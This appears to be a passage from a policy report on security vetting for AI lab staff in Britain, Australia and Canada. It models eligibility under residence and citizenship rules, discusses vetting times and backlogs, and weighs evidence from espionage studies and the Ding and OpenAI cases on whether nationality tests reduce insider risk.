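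The discretionary column matters more for planning than the eligible one. If sponsors and vetting agencies accepted every discretionary case except the 15 recent arrivals, the number who could go forward would rise from 50 to 85 at SC and from 40 to 85 at both DV and Canadian Secret, but would stay at 50 at NV1. An Australian office can therefore estimate its share fairly well from a list of passports, while a British or Canadian office has to ask how its sponsor treats incomplete histories. Without that information, the estimate for DV ranges from 40% to 85%, which is too wide to support a bid.

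Some eligible staff still could not read everything. Ten of the 50 eligible for SC are not British citizens, so only 40 could work on a project that included documents marked for UK eyes only. If the material were for Canadian eyes only, the same ten permanent residents would be excluded, leaving 30 of the 40 people eligible for Canadian Secret.

### The effect of the residence threshold

A British sponsor can greatly change the eligible share by changing the number of years of residence it requires. The table below applies a strict cut-off to the invented team, with no exceptions. The middle column counts only unbroken residence up to the present. The last column also counts the years that returned citizens spent in Britain before they left, assumed to total at least ten.

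| Years required | Eligible, unbroken residence only | Eligible, earlier residence counted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 85 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 |

Raising the residence requirement from three years to five removes 25 people, because all the allied nationals in this team have lived in Britain for exactly four years. In a real team they would have arrived at different times, so the share of staff who could be cleared would fall more gradually. It may still drop sharply at some thresholds if the lab hired many people in a short period, and an employer should find out which thresholds those are before it argues with a sponsor about a year or two.

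Not every organisation uses years of residence as a cut-off. The Welsh Parliament asks applicants whether they have lived in the UK for three years but does not automatically exclude those who have not (Senedd, *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?*, 2020).

Fast growth lowers the share of a lab's foreign staff who meet a residence requirement. Suppose the foreign staff grows by 25% a year, every new recruit moves to the country to take the job, and nobody leaves. Only those who joined at least five years ago have five years' residence, so their share of the foreign staff is 1 ÷ 1.25⁵, or about 33%. The share with three years is 51%, and the share with ten years is 11%. If the foreign staff doubled every year instead, only about 3% would have five years. These growth rates are invented, and the true shares would be higher if a lab also recruited foreigners already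 living in the country, for example from local universities. The calculation suggests that a young, fast-growing lab could have a much lower eligible share than an older one with the same mix of nationalities.

Canada publishes no residence threshold, but the CSIS assessment could have a similar effect. If CSIS accepted eight years of Canadian history as enough, the ten naturalised citizens would move from discretionary to eligible at Secret, raising the eligible total from 40 to 50. If it also accepted four years of Canadian history plus information from an allied government, the total would be 75. Adding the returned citizens, whose missing years were in the United States, would bring it to 85.

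In Australia, the result depends instead on what AGSVA can verify. The NV1 figure of 50 assumes that it can confirm what the naturalised citizens did in their last two years in Brazil. If it could not, the figure would be 40. If it also could not confirm the returned citizens' time in California, the figure would be 30, all lifelong residents.

### The effect of naturalisation

Staff build up years of residence just by staying, but they have to apply for citizenship. The next table shows the invented team two years later, with nobody having joined or left. In the third column, no one has changed citizenship. In the last column, all ten permanent residents and all 25 allied nationals have become citizens of the host country, which Australian and Canadian law would generally allow in that time if they held permanent residence early enough. British sponsors are assumed to want five years of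 residence for SC and ten for DV.

| Rule | Eligible now | After two years, no new citizens | After two years, 35 new citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| DV | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| NV1 | 50 | 50 | 85 |
| PV | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Canadian Secret | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Canadian Top Secret | 30 | 40 | 50 |

The allied nationals become eligible for SC once they reach six years of residence, whether or not they have become British. Citizenship would help them only with restricted posts and documents.

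Waiting alone does not make any more staff eligible for NV1. Naturalisation makes 35 more people eligible, if AGSVA can verify the four years that the allied nationals spent abroad within the ten-year period. An Australian office that expects classified work therefore has good reason to help its staff apply for citizenship, and should do so well before it bids. A British office would gain much less from doing so.

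Canadian Top Secret clearance depends on both citizenship and time in Canada. After two years, the naturalised citizens have ten full years in Canada and become eligible. The permanent residents have already lived in Canada long enough and need only citizenship. The allied nationals need more time even after they become citizens, because Canadian records cover only six of the ten years that officials check.

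Naturalisation does not change the number of staff eligible for PV. It takes 35 people out of the excluded group, but they become discretionary rather than eligible because AGSVA still has to verify their earlier lives abroad. A lab that needs PV-cleared staff will mostly have to find citizens who grew up in Australia or whose years overseas are easy to document.

The last column is close to the best case for a lab. Some of the 35 would not want a new citizenship, some would have to give up their old one, and others would leave the lab. If 20 of the new Australian citizens took jobs elsewhere and the lab replaced them with recruits straight from abroad, the NV1 figure would fall from 85 to 65.

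To repeat these calculations for its own staff, a lab would need to know all the citizenships each person holds, their immigration status, the date they arrived and any long periods abroad. Right-to-work records will usually supply only part of this. The lab should count each technical team separately, because a company with 60 eligible people out of 100 may still have none among the four who know how to repair its model.

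## Planning hiring around vetting times and backlogs

A clearance can take from a few weeks to most of a year, depending on the country and the level. A lab that bids for classified work has to plan for that wait as well as for the share of its staff who could qualify. Official processing times are less useful than they seem, because each agency starts and stops counting at a different point.

### Target and actual times

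UKSV aims to complete 85% of routine SC and CTC cases within 25 days and 85% of routine DV cases within 95 days, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). The report also gives a separate 200-day target for DV renewals, which UKSV introduced in April 2022.

When an MP asked in November 2025 for the average vetting time at each level, the minister, Dan Jarvis, replied only that UKSV was meeting its targets (*Vetting*, 2025, republished on Parallel Parliament). He added that UKSV regularly reviews its targets with the departments it serves, so the 25- and 95-day targets may have changed. Even if they haven't, they cover only 85% of cases and set no limit on how long the rest can take.

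Australia is more open. AGSVA (2026) published these median times, in business days, on 26 November 2026.

| Clearance | Target | Last 12 months | Same, in weeks | Column headed 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 21 | 4 | 19 |
| NV1 | 70 | 70 | 14 | 53 |
| NV2 | 100 | 105 | 21 | 75 |
| PV | 180 | 184 | 37 | 116 |
| PV, priority cases | 90 | 84 | 17 | 82 |

It is unclear which year the last column covers, because AGSVA presents it as data for the current financial year, 2026–27, but labels it 2025–26. If it covers the months since July 2026, vetting has recently become much faster, but if it covers the year to June 2026, vetting has become much slower since then. The first reading seems more likely, but a lab would be safer planning on the 12-month figures.

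Canada's CSP has in the past aimed to finish simple Reliability checks within seven business days and simple Secret cases within 75 (about 15 weeks). Complex cases take longer. A lab should ask the CSP for its current times before promising a department a start date.

### What each clock leaves out

The British targets appear to be in calendar days, since the NAO describes 180 days as half a year. The 95-day target for DV is therefore about 14 weeks, the same as AGSVA's 70 business days for NV1.

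UKSV counts net days, so it stops the clock while a case is with a third party it cannot control. A candidate whose file spends two months with an outside body could wait five months and still count as on target. The count may also end before the department has made its decision. According to *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulator ONR took an average of 12 days over the previous decade to assess a DV case after receiving UKSV's findings, but 38 days in the most recent year. If UKSV took its full 95 days, a nuclear candidate would have waited about 133 days.

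AGSVA starts counting vetting time only after it has verified that the candidate's forms and documents are complete. AGSVA's *Service Level Charter* (2023) allows another 30 business days for this check and aims to finish it on time in 85% of cases. For NV1, the two stages add up to 100 business days, or 20 weeks. The targets cover only routine cases. AGSVA classes a case as complex if it has found a concern, has referred the case for an extra external check, or is waiting for something outside its control, such as an eligibility waiver. The published target would therefore not cover the French engineer in Sydney while his sponsor decided whether to request an exception.

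In Canada, a candidate still waiting for a foreign police certificate has not yet joined the CSP's queue.

None of these figures separates out people who have lived abroad, who probably wait longer. Jarvis told an MP in April 2026 that times vary with the complexity of a person's background, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026), but he declined to give the longest wait. MPs asked Patricia Dreghorn, UKSV's chief executive, whether Brexit had made overseas checks harder. She said it had not affected vetting, but that she could not publicly discuss checks on residence and foreign criminality, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

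A lab therefore has to guess how long vetting will take. The Institute for Government says DV can take more than six months, which seems a sensible planning figure for an engineer just back from California. For SC, two or three months would be a cautious allowance for someone with a similar history.

A lab can reduce some of the delay itself. The NAO reported that incomplete forms and missed appointments add to delays. A security officer who spends an afternoon checking each new hire's addresses, dates and referees before submission could plausibly save several weeks.

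### How the British backlog built up

The British vetting service, UKSV, broke down in 2021 and took nearly three years to recover. This is the best guide to what happens when demand for vetting rises faster than an agency can hire. The table uses the NAO's figures, and the normal caseloads are the number of cases the NAO would have expected UKSV to hold if it were meeting its targets.

| Measure | Target or normal level | Worst month | November 2022 |
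|---|---|---|---|
| DV cases completed within 95 days | 85% | 7% (April 2022) | 54% |
| SC and CTC cases completed within 25 days | 85% | 15% (September 2022) | 36% |
| DV cases in hand | 4,700 | 14,600 (June 2022) | 11,700 |
| SC and CTC cases in hand | 11,300 | 27,900 (November 2022) | 27,900 |

Demand had fallen during the pandemic. As recruitment resumed in 2021–22, requests rose by 57% for DV and by 60% for SC and CTC. UKSV plans its staffing from forecasts that departments submit each October for the following financial year. In 2021–22, the forecasts were too low in 11 months out of 12.

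In 2018, 2019 and 2020, UKSV coped with pressure by extending some DV clearances for 12 months instead of reviewing them. Many of the postponed reviews fell due in 2021–22, which made the surge worse. UKSV did not record which DV requests were new and which were renewals, so it could not tell how large the effect would be.

UKSV was also understaffed. In April 2021, it had 669 full-time staff and needed an estimated 985. A Cabinet Office recruitment freeze then slowed hiring, and a year later UKSV was still 237 short. Its case-handling system, built in 2014, had regular outages. The Cabinet Office had tried to replace the system with a £19 million project that went £9 million over budget and failed.

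In 2022, UKSV gave priority to people who needed a DV for the first time. Their average wait fell from 177 days in April to 98 in November, while the average for renewals rose from 190 to 255. UKSV also extended most DV clearances due for renewal by another year, which accounted for 1,200 of the 2,900 cases cut from the backlog. As a result, people with access to TOP SECRET material went longer without a full review. Cleared staff and their managers are supposed to complete an annual appraisal form that might reveal a problem in the meantime, but UKSV had received only 49% of the forms due over the previous two years.

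UKSV's performance on SC and CTC worsened in the first half of 2022 while it concentrated on new DV cases, so lab staff who needed SC would not have benefited. When the vetting system is under strain, a lab's place in the queue depends on which clearances ministers and senior officials care about most that year, and a private AI company may not be a high priority.

The Public Accounts Committee, which follows up the NAO's work in the House of Commons, questioned officials in February 2023 and published its report in May. According to techUK's *Committee of Public Accounts publish report on 'The Performance of UK Security Vetting'*, the committee concluded that the Cabinet Office had failed to bring vetting under control and relied too heavily on departments' forecasts. The committee asked for a date for clearing the backlog and a plan to stop postponing renewals.

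UKSV launched a stabilisation programme in April 2023. Dreghorn (2024), in *Vetting better*, mainly credits extra staff, including a team on loan from HM Revenue and Customs, and simpler processes, such as central booking of interviews. Ministers set the order of recovery, according to Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2024). UKSV brought waits for new DV cases back to target in June 2023 and cleared most of the SC and CTC queue by November. Renewals came last, and UKSV completed the programme on 1 April 2024.

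Ministers have said ever since that UKSV is on target. This is plausible, because the departments that pay for the service would probably complain if it were false, but outsiders can't check it. Jarvis told the Commons in October 2025 that UKSV was processing cases within agreed times. The MP for Barrow, where Britain builds its nuclear submarines, replied that constituents had lost job offers because of clearance delays.

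After the Mandelson case, the prime minister commissioned Sir Adrian Fulford to review the vetting system, under the *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026). If the review leads to extra checks, waits could lengthen again unless UKSV also gets more staff.

### What a new hire can do while waiting

In Britain, an employer can make a job offer conditional on clearance, and a candidate who accepts and then fails vetting cannot take up the role. A lab has more flexibility than a government department because it usually has plenty of unclassified work. It can hire the person outright and make only the classified assignment conditional. The contract should specify what happens to the job if the person never gets clearance.

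Government guidance has allowed people who have passed only the BPSS to have occasional supervised access to SECRET material. SC gives similar access to TOP SECRET material, and its target time is 70 days shorter than DV's, so a lab may want to get SC first for an engineer who will eventually need DV. Supervised access doesn't suit work that someone must do alone at a keyboard every day, as is common when a lab is installing a model.

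The Foreign Office also has a Fit and Proper Person exemption. An MP asked how many people without the necessary clearance had received one in 2025, and whether any guidance covered it. The minister declined to answer, according to UK Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026). Because the exemption has no published rules, a lab should not build a project plan around it.

Australia's protective security framework has allowed a sponsor to grant temporary access after a risk assessment, either for up to three months in a year or while AGSVA processes the application. The sponsor must supervise the person throughout. Access to TOP SECRET material requires an existing NV1 clearance, and temporary access normally excludes caveated material. These terms predate Release 2026, so a sponsor should check that they still apply. Three months would cover most of a typical NV1 wait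 but less than half of a typical PV wait.

Canada's rules are stricter on job offers. The Directive on Security Screening requires a person to hold a valid status or clearance before a department can make an unconditional offer. The directive applies only to departments, so a Toronto lab can still employ someone for its own unclassified research while they wait. For urgent classified work, the department may be able to use the four-month temporary access described earlier.

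### How many people will be waiting

The number of people waiting for clearance equals the number hired per year multiplied by the average wait in years (Little's law). A lab that hires 40 people a year into cleared posts, with an average wait of six months, will have about 20 people (40 × 0.5) at any time who cannot yet do the cleared work. It needs either enough unclassified work for those 20 or a contract that doesn't depend on them.

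The NAO's normal caseloads follow from the same arithmetic. UKSV received an average of 17,900 DV requests a year, so at 95 days each, about 4,700 would be open at any time (17,900 × 95 ÷ 365).

The average in this calculation has to be the mean, which a few slow cases can raise a lot. Suppose that 34 of the 40 hires wait four months and the other six, who have complicated histories abroad, wait 17. The mean is just under six months, so about 20 people are waiting at any time. The six slow cases are only 15% of the year's hires but account for between eight and nine of those 20. A lab that used the median of four months would expect only 13 people to be waiting. AGSVA publishes medians, so labs that rely on its figures will tend to make this kind of underestimate.

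On these figures, a lab can reduce the number of people waiting most by shortening the slowest cases. If early preparation cut the six slow waits from 17 months to ten, the number waiting would fall from 20 to about 16. Cutting two weeks from each of the other 34 waits would reduce it by only one or two.

A lab can sometimes ask its sponsor to mark an urgent case as a priority. At the time of the NAO's report, British departments could do this for up to 3% of their requests. UKSV aimed to complete 90% of priority cases within 10 days for SC and 30 days for DV. A department that sends 200 requests a year would have six priority places to share among its contractors and its own staff.

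### What a sudden mandate would do to the queue

Suppose the British government required 5,000 lab staff to hold clearances and all of them applied in the same week. The table assumes that UKSV starts on target, completes as many cases each year as it normally receives, and handles them in the order they arrive. The SC column includes CTC cases because UKSV reports the two together.

| | SC | DV |
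|---|---|---|
| Normal requests per year | 164,700 | 17,900 |
| Cases in hand before the mandate | 11,300 | 4,700 |
| Cases in hand after it | 16,300 | 9,700 |
| Wait before | 25 days | 95 days |
| Wait after | 36 days | 198 days |

The mandate would be a nuisance if it required SC, but if it required DV, it would roughly double the wait for everyone who applied afterwards, including submarine engineers and diplomats. The level of clearance therefore matters at least as much as the number of people. A proposal to vet everyone who can reach a frontier model's weights would be far easier to carry out at SC than at DV.

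The longer wait would last until UKSV completed more cases than it received. With spare capacity for 1,000 DV cases a year, it would need five years to clear the additional 5,000, and with spare capacity for 2,500 it would need two. Alex Chisholm, then the Cabinet Office's top official, told the Public Accounts Committee that UKSV had completed more than 2,000 DV cases in December 2022. At that rate, it would clear the additional cases in about ten months. But UKSV reached that rate during an emergency, when it was deferring renewals and rewarding staff for closing more cases.

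These figures are rough, because the averages of 164,700 and 17,900 date from 2018 to 2022 and current demand is not public. The calculation also treats lab staff as typical applicants, but many would have histories abroad, and their cases would take more of a vetting officer's time.

The government could prioritise lab staff, but then other people would wait longer, as those due for renewal did in 2022. It could also hire more vetting officers, but this takes time because experienced staff have to vet and train them. UKSV needed about a year to recover even after getting approval for a much larger workforce. A mandate with 12 to 18 months' notice would be much less disruptive than one that took effect at once. If the 5,000 applied evenly over two years, they would add 14% to annual DV demand.

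A mandate could also cause a second surge. DV reviews are due every seven years, so 5,000 people cleared in 2028 would all need renewal in 2035. The Cabinet Office could avoid this by giving some of them earlier review dates from the start.

The same problem would arise in Australia, where AGSVA asks sponsors to estimate their clearance needs 12 months ahead and to warn it of any significant change. A lab that expects to win a large contract should tell its sponsor how many clearances it is likely to need before the contract is signed, even if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

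### Whether delay loses candidates

Employers worry about losing good candidates to other jobs during vetting, and the evidence on this is mixed. The number of cancelled DV applications was 19% higher in April to November 2022 than in the same months of 2021. UKSV told the National Audit Office that people most often cancel because they have found another job. Hencke (2023) reported in Byline Times that the delays were putting off the best candidates for Whitehall posts.

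Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, looked into the figures and told the committee that he saw no evidence that vetting was losing good candidates. Renewals made up 146 of the 216 cancellations in October 2022 and 125 of the 202 in November. The people renewing already had clearances and may have retired or moved to posts that no longer required them. Cancellations had also grown only in line with the total number of cases.

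That still leaves 70 new applicants who dropped out in October and 77 in November. Some probably left because of the wait, though others may have expected to fail or missed a deadline. Devine admitted that the government did not know how many people had left for other jobs. The figures also leave out anyone who saw the likely wait and never applied. When an MP asked in December 2025 how delays had affected recruitment, Jarvis again pointed to the targets, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025).

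A lab probably faces less risk of losing someone before they start, because it can employ and pay them during vetting. The greater risk may be that a researcher who joined to work on a classified project leaves after spending eight months on something else, since they will hear from other labs and AI researchers are easy to poach.

### What automation has saved

Automation has saved the most time on simple checks. In 2022, the British government introduced a check for airport workers, and UKSV built the computer system for it. Chisholm said the system returned results within five days at first and, later that year, within one day. The check covers identity, five years of history, and criminal and government records, but doesn't include an interview or a financial review.

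The savings from automation are harder to measure at higher clearance levels. Chisholm said about 20% of UKSV's work was digital in early 2023 and he expected this to reach 40% within a few years, mostly through SC and CTC. He also said UKSV's resources had grown by about 20% in a year, while monthly DV completions had more than doubled from about 800. Automation can't account for all of the increase in DV completions, because UKSV had also moved staff to new DV cases and was putting many renewals through a lighter data check.

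Larger plans have repeatedly failed. UKSV's Vetting Transformation Programme was meant to bring in new clearance levels, continuous checks and clearances that people could take between departments. Dunton (2024) reported in *Cabinet Office scraps 'ambitious and expensive' vetting transformation programme* that the Cabinet Office closed the programme in 2024 because its main customers could not afford it and preferred smaller improvements.

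Australia's online vetting system, myClearance, was similarly disappointing. AGSVA launched it in November 2022, and ANAO found in a 2024 audit that the Department of Defence had been only partly effective in buying and introducing it. Defence cut testing short and later dropped several planned features, including continuous assessment of clearance holders and automatic sharing of information about risks. Applicants still use the system, but it does less of the vetting than planned.

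The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most American background checks, said in June 2026 that AI was cutting them from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official said the agency was trying to have AI make many very small decisions and pass the results to a human.

A candidate should not expect a clearance within hours, because the background check is only one stage between the request and the decision. Official figures show that the whole process still took months shortly before the claim. The US government's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) puts the average at 92 days for a first Secret clearance and 205 for a first Top Secret one. For company staff, the agency's figures for October to December 2025 were 156 and 227 days, according to ClearanceJobs, an American recruitment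 site. Both sets of figures cover only the fastest 90% of cases. They predate the June announcement, so they cannot show whether AI has helped since, but later editions should.

Automation is also likely to help staff who have lived abroad least. A computer can search British criminal records and credit files in seconds, but it can't speed up replies from foreign police forces or former landlords. If automated checks cut the wait from 25 days to five for people who have always lived in Britain, while a colleague with six years abroad still waits three months, managers under pressure to staff a project will have a stronger reason to choose people who have never lived abroad.

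## Judging whether nationality and residence tests reduce insider risk

Insider risk is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or damages what they can reach. Nationality and residence tests are meant to reduce it, but they also exclude staff the lab would otherwise use. Australia's rules excluded half of the invented team of 100. The evidence suggests that people with foreign ties are more likely to spy than others. But spies are so rare that a rule based on nationality probably excludes hundreds of innocent people for each spy it stops.

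### The case for the tests

A foreign government can pressure its citizens abroad, for example by refusing to renew a passport or threatening relatives at home. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law also requires Chinese citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

This argument supports a test of family ties better than a test of citizenship. If an engineer with parents in Shenzhen became British, the parents would still live there and an official could still threaten them. A Chinese citizen with no close family in China might be harder to threaten than many British citizens.

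The argument for residence tests is that a foreign intelligence service may have recruited an applicant during years that vetters cannot check. *How hostile nations use US legal residency to spy*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, distinguishes spies who arrive on a secret mission from immigrants who decide to spy after they arrive. A residence requirement mainly helps against the first group, because their handlers must support them for years before they get access. It does little about people who decide to spy later. It can also miss older recruitment, because once an applicant has lived in Britain for ten years, recruitment at a university abroad falls outside the period that vetters normally check.

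Supporters also argue that a citizen is easier to hold to account. Citizenship makes fleeing abroad less attractive but does not prevent it. Edward Snowden, an American citizen who leaked NSA documents in 2013, went to Hong Kong and then Russia and has never stood trial.

### The case against the tests

Some of the most damaging spies have been native-born citizens with clearances. John Walker, a US Navy radioman who handled codes, would have passed both the nationality and residence tests, yet he betrayed American secrets for about 20 years until his arrest in 1985.

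Opponents also say that the tests exclude many people to stop very few, and that some of those excluded will take their skills to a rival. The best-known example is the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. The United States withdrew his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links, and in 1955 he left for China, where he led the missile programme. His case shows how much damage one exclusion can do, but it is little evidence of how often excluded people leave. In the Carnegie study of 100 Chinese-trained AI researchers in America, only ten had moved to Chinese institutions six years later. Presumably few of them had faced a clearance rule, though, and a lab that excluded people from its most interesting work might lose a larger share.

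### What studies of American spies found

The longest-running research comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department set up after the Walker case. PERSEREC collects public information about Americans who have committed espionage and related offences. Its four reports covered 117 people in 1992, 150 in 2002, 173 in 2008 (according to beSpacific) and 209 in 2017.

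The 2017 report, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, is the most useful here because it looks separately at the 67 people who began spying in 1990 or later. Money was a motive for 28% of them and divided loyalties for 22%. About 60% volunteered, often by approaching a foreign government or another recipient through an embassy, and 40% were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60% of the recruits, or only about a quarter of the 67, and family or friends recruited the rest. Many of the volunteers may have had nothing to hide when they were vetted.

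The 2008 report gives more support to the tests. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Herbig found that offenders since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign ties, although 65% of American spies were still native-born. Only about 6% of American citizens were naturalised at the time, so if the other 35% of spies were naturalised, a naturalised citizen was about eight times as likely as a native-born one to become a known spy. The right comparison would be with people who had access to secrets, among whom naturalised citizens may be more common than in the general population, for example as translators.

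The 2008 report also found that coercion was becoming a less common motive. This only slightly weakens the argument about threats to relatives, because a study of American citizens cannot show how often foreign governments coerce their own citizens.

Herbig's 2008 report found that divided loyalty was the sole or main motive in about half of cases since 1990, according to the History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, compared with 22% in the 2017 report. This difference does not show that divided loyalty became less common, because the later report covers more years, gives more attention to related offences such as leaks and illegal exports, and may have classified motives differently.

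The best evidence in favour of checking applicants' histories comes from a very small group. Of the 11 people in the 2008 report who began spying after 2000, nine held clearances, according to The Washington Times (2008). Three of the nine had hidden parts of their past, invented identities or used false documents when they applied. Six of the 11 had foreign relatives, close friends or business connections, and four were naturalised citizens. Herbig said that 11 cases were too few to establish a trend.

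### Why most cleared spies are citizens

The United States generally gives clearances only to citizens, so most cleared spies will be citizens however risky foreign nationals are. PERSEREC also studied only American citizens in its 2008 report. These studies therefore don't show that foreign nationals are no more dangerous than citizens, even though nearly every well-known American spy was a citizen.

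The effect remains even if a government clears a few foreign nationals. Suppose it clears 99,000 citizens and 1,000 foreign nationals, and one in 1,000 of the citizens and one in 100 of the foreign nationals becomes a spy. Then 99 citizens and ten foreign nationals would be spies. Citizens would make up 91% of the spies, even though each foreign national was ten times as likely to be one.

A low number of foreign spies among cleared staff might mean that the citizenship rule works, or only that it leaves hardly any foreigners to count. A researcher would need to compare similar jobs with and without the rule to measure its effect. Canada comes closest to offering this comparison because it clears non-citizens at Secret but not at Top Secret, but the two levels also differ in the material they cover and in how closely officials vet people.

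### How often foreign-born people spy

A study by Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, avoids part of this problem by including people without clearances. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), he identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil from 1990 to 2019, of whom 890 were born abroad, 583 were native-born and 12 had unknown origins. He estimated the yearly chance of being an identified spy at one in 2.2 million for someone born abroad and one in 13.1 million for a native-born American, so foreign-born people were about six times as likely to be identified.

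Nowrasteh put the yearly chance for people born in China at one in 404,000, about 32 times the native-born rate. He counted 276 people who had spied for China, but only 184 of all the spies in his data were born there, so at least 92 of China's spies, or a third, were born elsewhere. A lab that excluded only people born in China would have missed them.

These rates are a rough guide to the risk at an AI lab. Nowrasteh counted people by birthplace, so his foreign-born group includes naturalised citizens, who would pass a citizenship test. He also included arms-export offences, such as selling weapons to Mexican drug cartels. These offences made up about two-thirds of the cases in which the government was the victim and over half of all cases. Companies were the victims in only 16.3% of cases, or about 240 in 30 years.

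The figures also cover only spies who were identified. The US Justice Department set up its China Initiative in 2018 to find and prosecute Chinese espionage, and investigators who look harder at one group will find more offenders in it. Nowrasteh suggests that many people who spy for China are technical experts with little training in espionage, who are easier to catch than professionals. Both effects could make foreign-born people look riskier than they are, but they seem unlikely to explain all of a sixfold difference.

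### The Google engineer Linwei Ding

Ding is a Chinese national who joined Google in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing confidential files three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models.

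In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the thefts as done for China's benefit. But on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires a connection to a foreign state. The judge found enough evidence of theft, but not enough that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government.

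On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He has appealed against his conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

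A citizenship test for access to these files would have excluded Ding. A three-year residence test probably would not have, because he had already worked at Google for three years when the thefts began. Whether a five- or ten-year test would have excluded him depends on how long he had lived in the United States before 2019.

The ruling makes Ding's case weaker evidence for the argument about state pressure. He founded an AI company in China in 2023 and applied to a government-sponsored talent programme there, according to Business Today (2026), so he seems to have had commercial motives. An American engineer might also steal files to start a company. A Chinese national probably finds it easier to start one in China, out of reach of Google's lawyers, but supporters of the nationality test usually give a different reason for it.

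American citizenship does not rule out a similar theft. A former engineer with both US and Chinese citizenship received 46 months in prison for stealing trade secrets about missile detection, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer. Only a ban on dual nationals would have excluded him, and the general clearance rules in Britain, Australia and Canada do not include one.

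### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, over an alleged plot to record conversations in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors have charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, but not with espionage. No court has found him guilty.

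He had lived in the United States for 15 years and been a permanent resident since 2020, according to his lawyers' court filings, which the Associated Press described in ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). If that is right, a ten-year residence test alone would not have excluded him. With the same history in Britain, he would have met the residence period that sponsors commonly use for DV, and in Canada he would have been eligible for Secret.

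A citizenship test would have excluded him, though perhaps not for much longer, since his lawyers said he had a naturalisation interview scheduled for November 2026. If someone can be too risky under the test in October and acceptable a few months later, the test cannot be measuring much about that person.

Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. If this is true, a DV interview might uncover that kind of connection whatever the candidate's nationality, provided the contact had begun by then and the candidate disclosed it. Prosecutors have not said what they think he wanted to do with the recordings.

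The case also illustrates the argument about accountability. Prosecutors pointed out that Saudi Arabia has no extradition treaty with the United States, and said that a Saudi military official paid for the defendant's wife and son to leave the day after his arrest. His lawyers replied that he had booked flights more than two weeks before the alleged installation because the family planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. In November a judge granted him $1 million bail, citing a lack of evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors then asked the court to revoke his release, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

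Even a strict citizenship rule might not have prevented what prosecutors allege. He had no authority to attend meetings in the conference room, so a rule about who may attend them would have changed nothing. To prevent it, the lab would have had to bar foreign nationals from the building, or at least from that floor. According to the FBI's account in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI found the device about two days after it was allegedly installed, and a camera added later recorded him checking behind the television. A locked door and an earlier camera would probably have helped more than a nationality rule. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

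### How many innocent people a nationality rule excludes

Nowrasteh's rates make it possible to estimate how many people a nationality rule would exclude for each spy it stopped. The estimate needs some assumptions:

- Foreign nationals at a lab start with the same yearly risk as foreign-born people in general, one in 2.2 million.
- Lab staff are 1,000 times as likely to spy as the average resident, because they can reach something worth stealing. This multiplier also allows for spies nobody catches.
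- Each person would have had access for five years.

The number of people excluded per spy is then 2,200,000 ÷ (1,000 × 5) = 440, of whom 439 would not have been spies.

The multiplier of 1,000 is a guess, so the table shows the number of innocent people for different multipliers. The last column uses Nowrasteh's rate for people born in China.

| How much likelier lab staff are to spy | Innocent people excluded per spy, all foreign nationals | Innocent people excluded per spy, Chinese nationals |
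|---|---|---|
| No likelier than average | About 440,000 | About 81,000 |
| 100 times | About 4,400 | About 810 |
| 1,000 times | 439 | 80 |
| 10,000 times | 43 | 7 |

A multiplier of 1,000 already seems to overstate the rule's benefit. With it, a lab with 1,000 foreign staff could expect two or three spies among them in five years, which is more than public cases suggest, though labs may not discover or report every theft. With a multiplier of 10,000, the lab would expect about 23.

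The figure of 439 also overstates the rule's benefit, because the lab would have to replace the people it excluded. If it replaced them with native-born citizens, those citizens would carry some risk too, one in 13.1 million before the multiplier. The lab would then have to exclude about 530 people to prevent one theft overall. If ordinary vetting would have caught half the spies in each group anyway, that number doubles to about 1,060.

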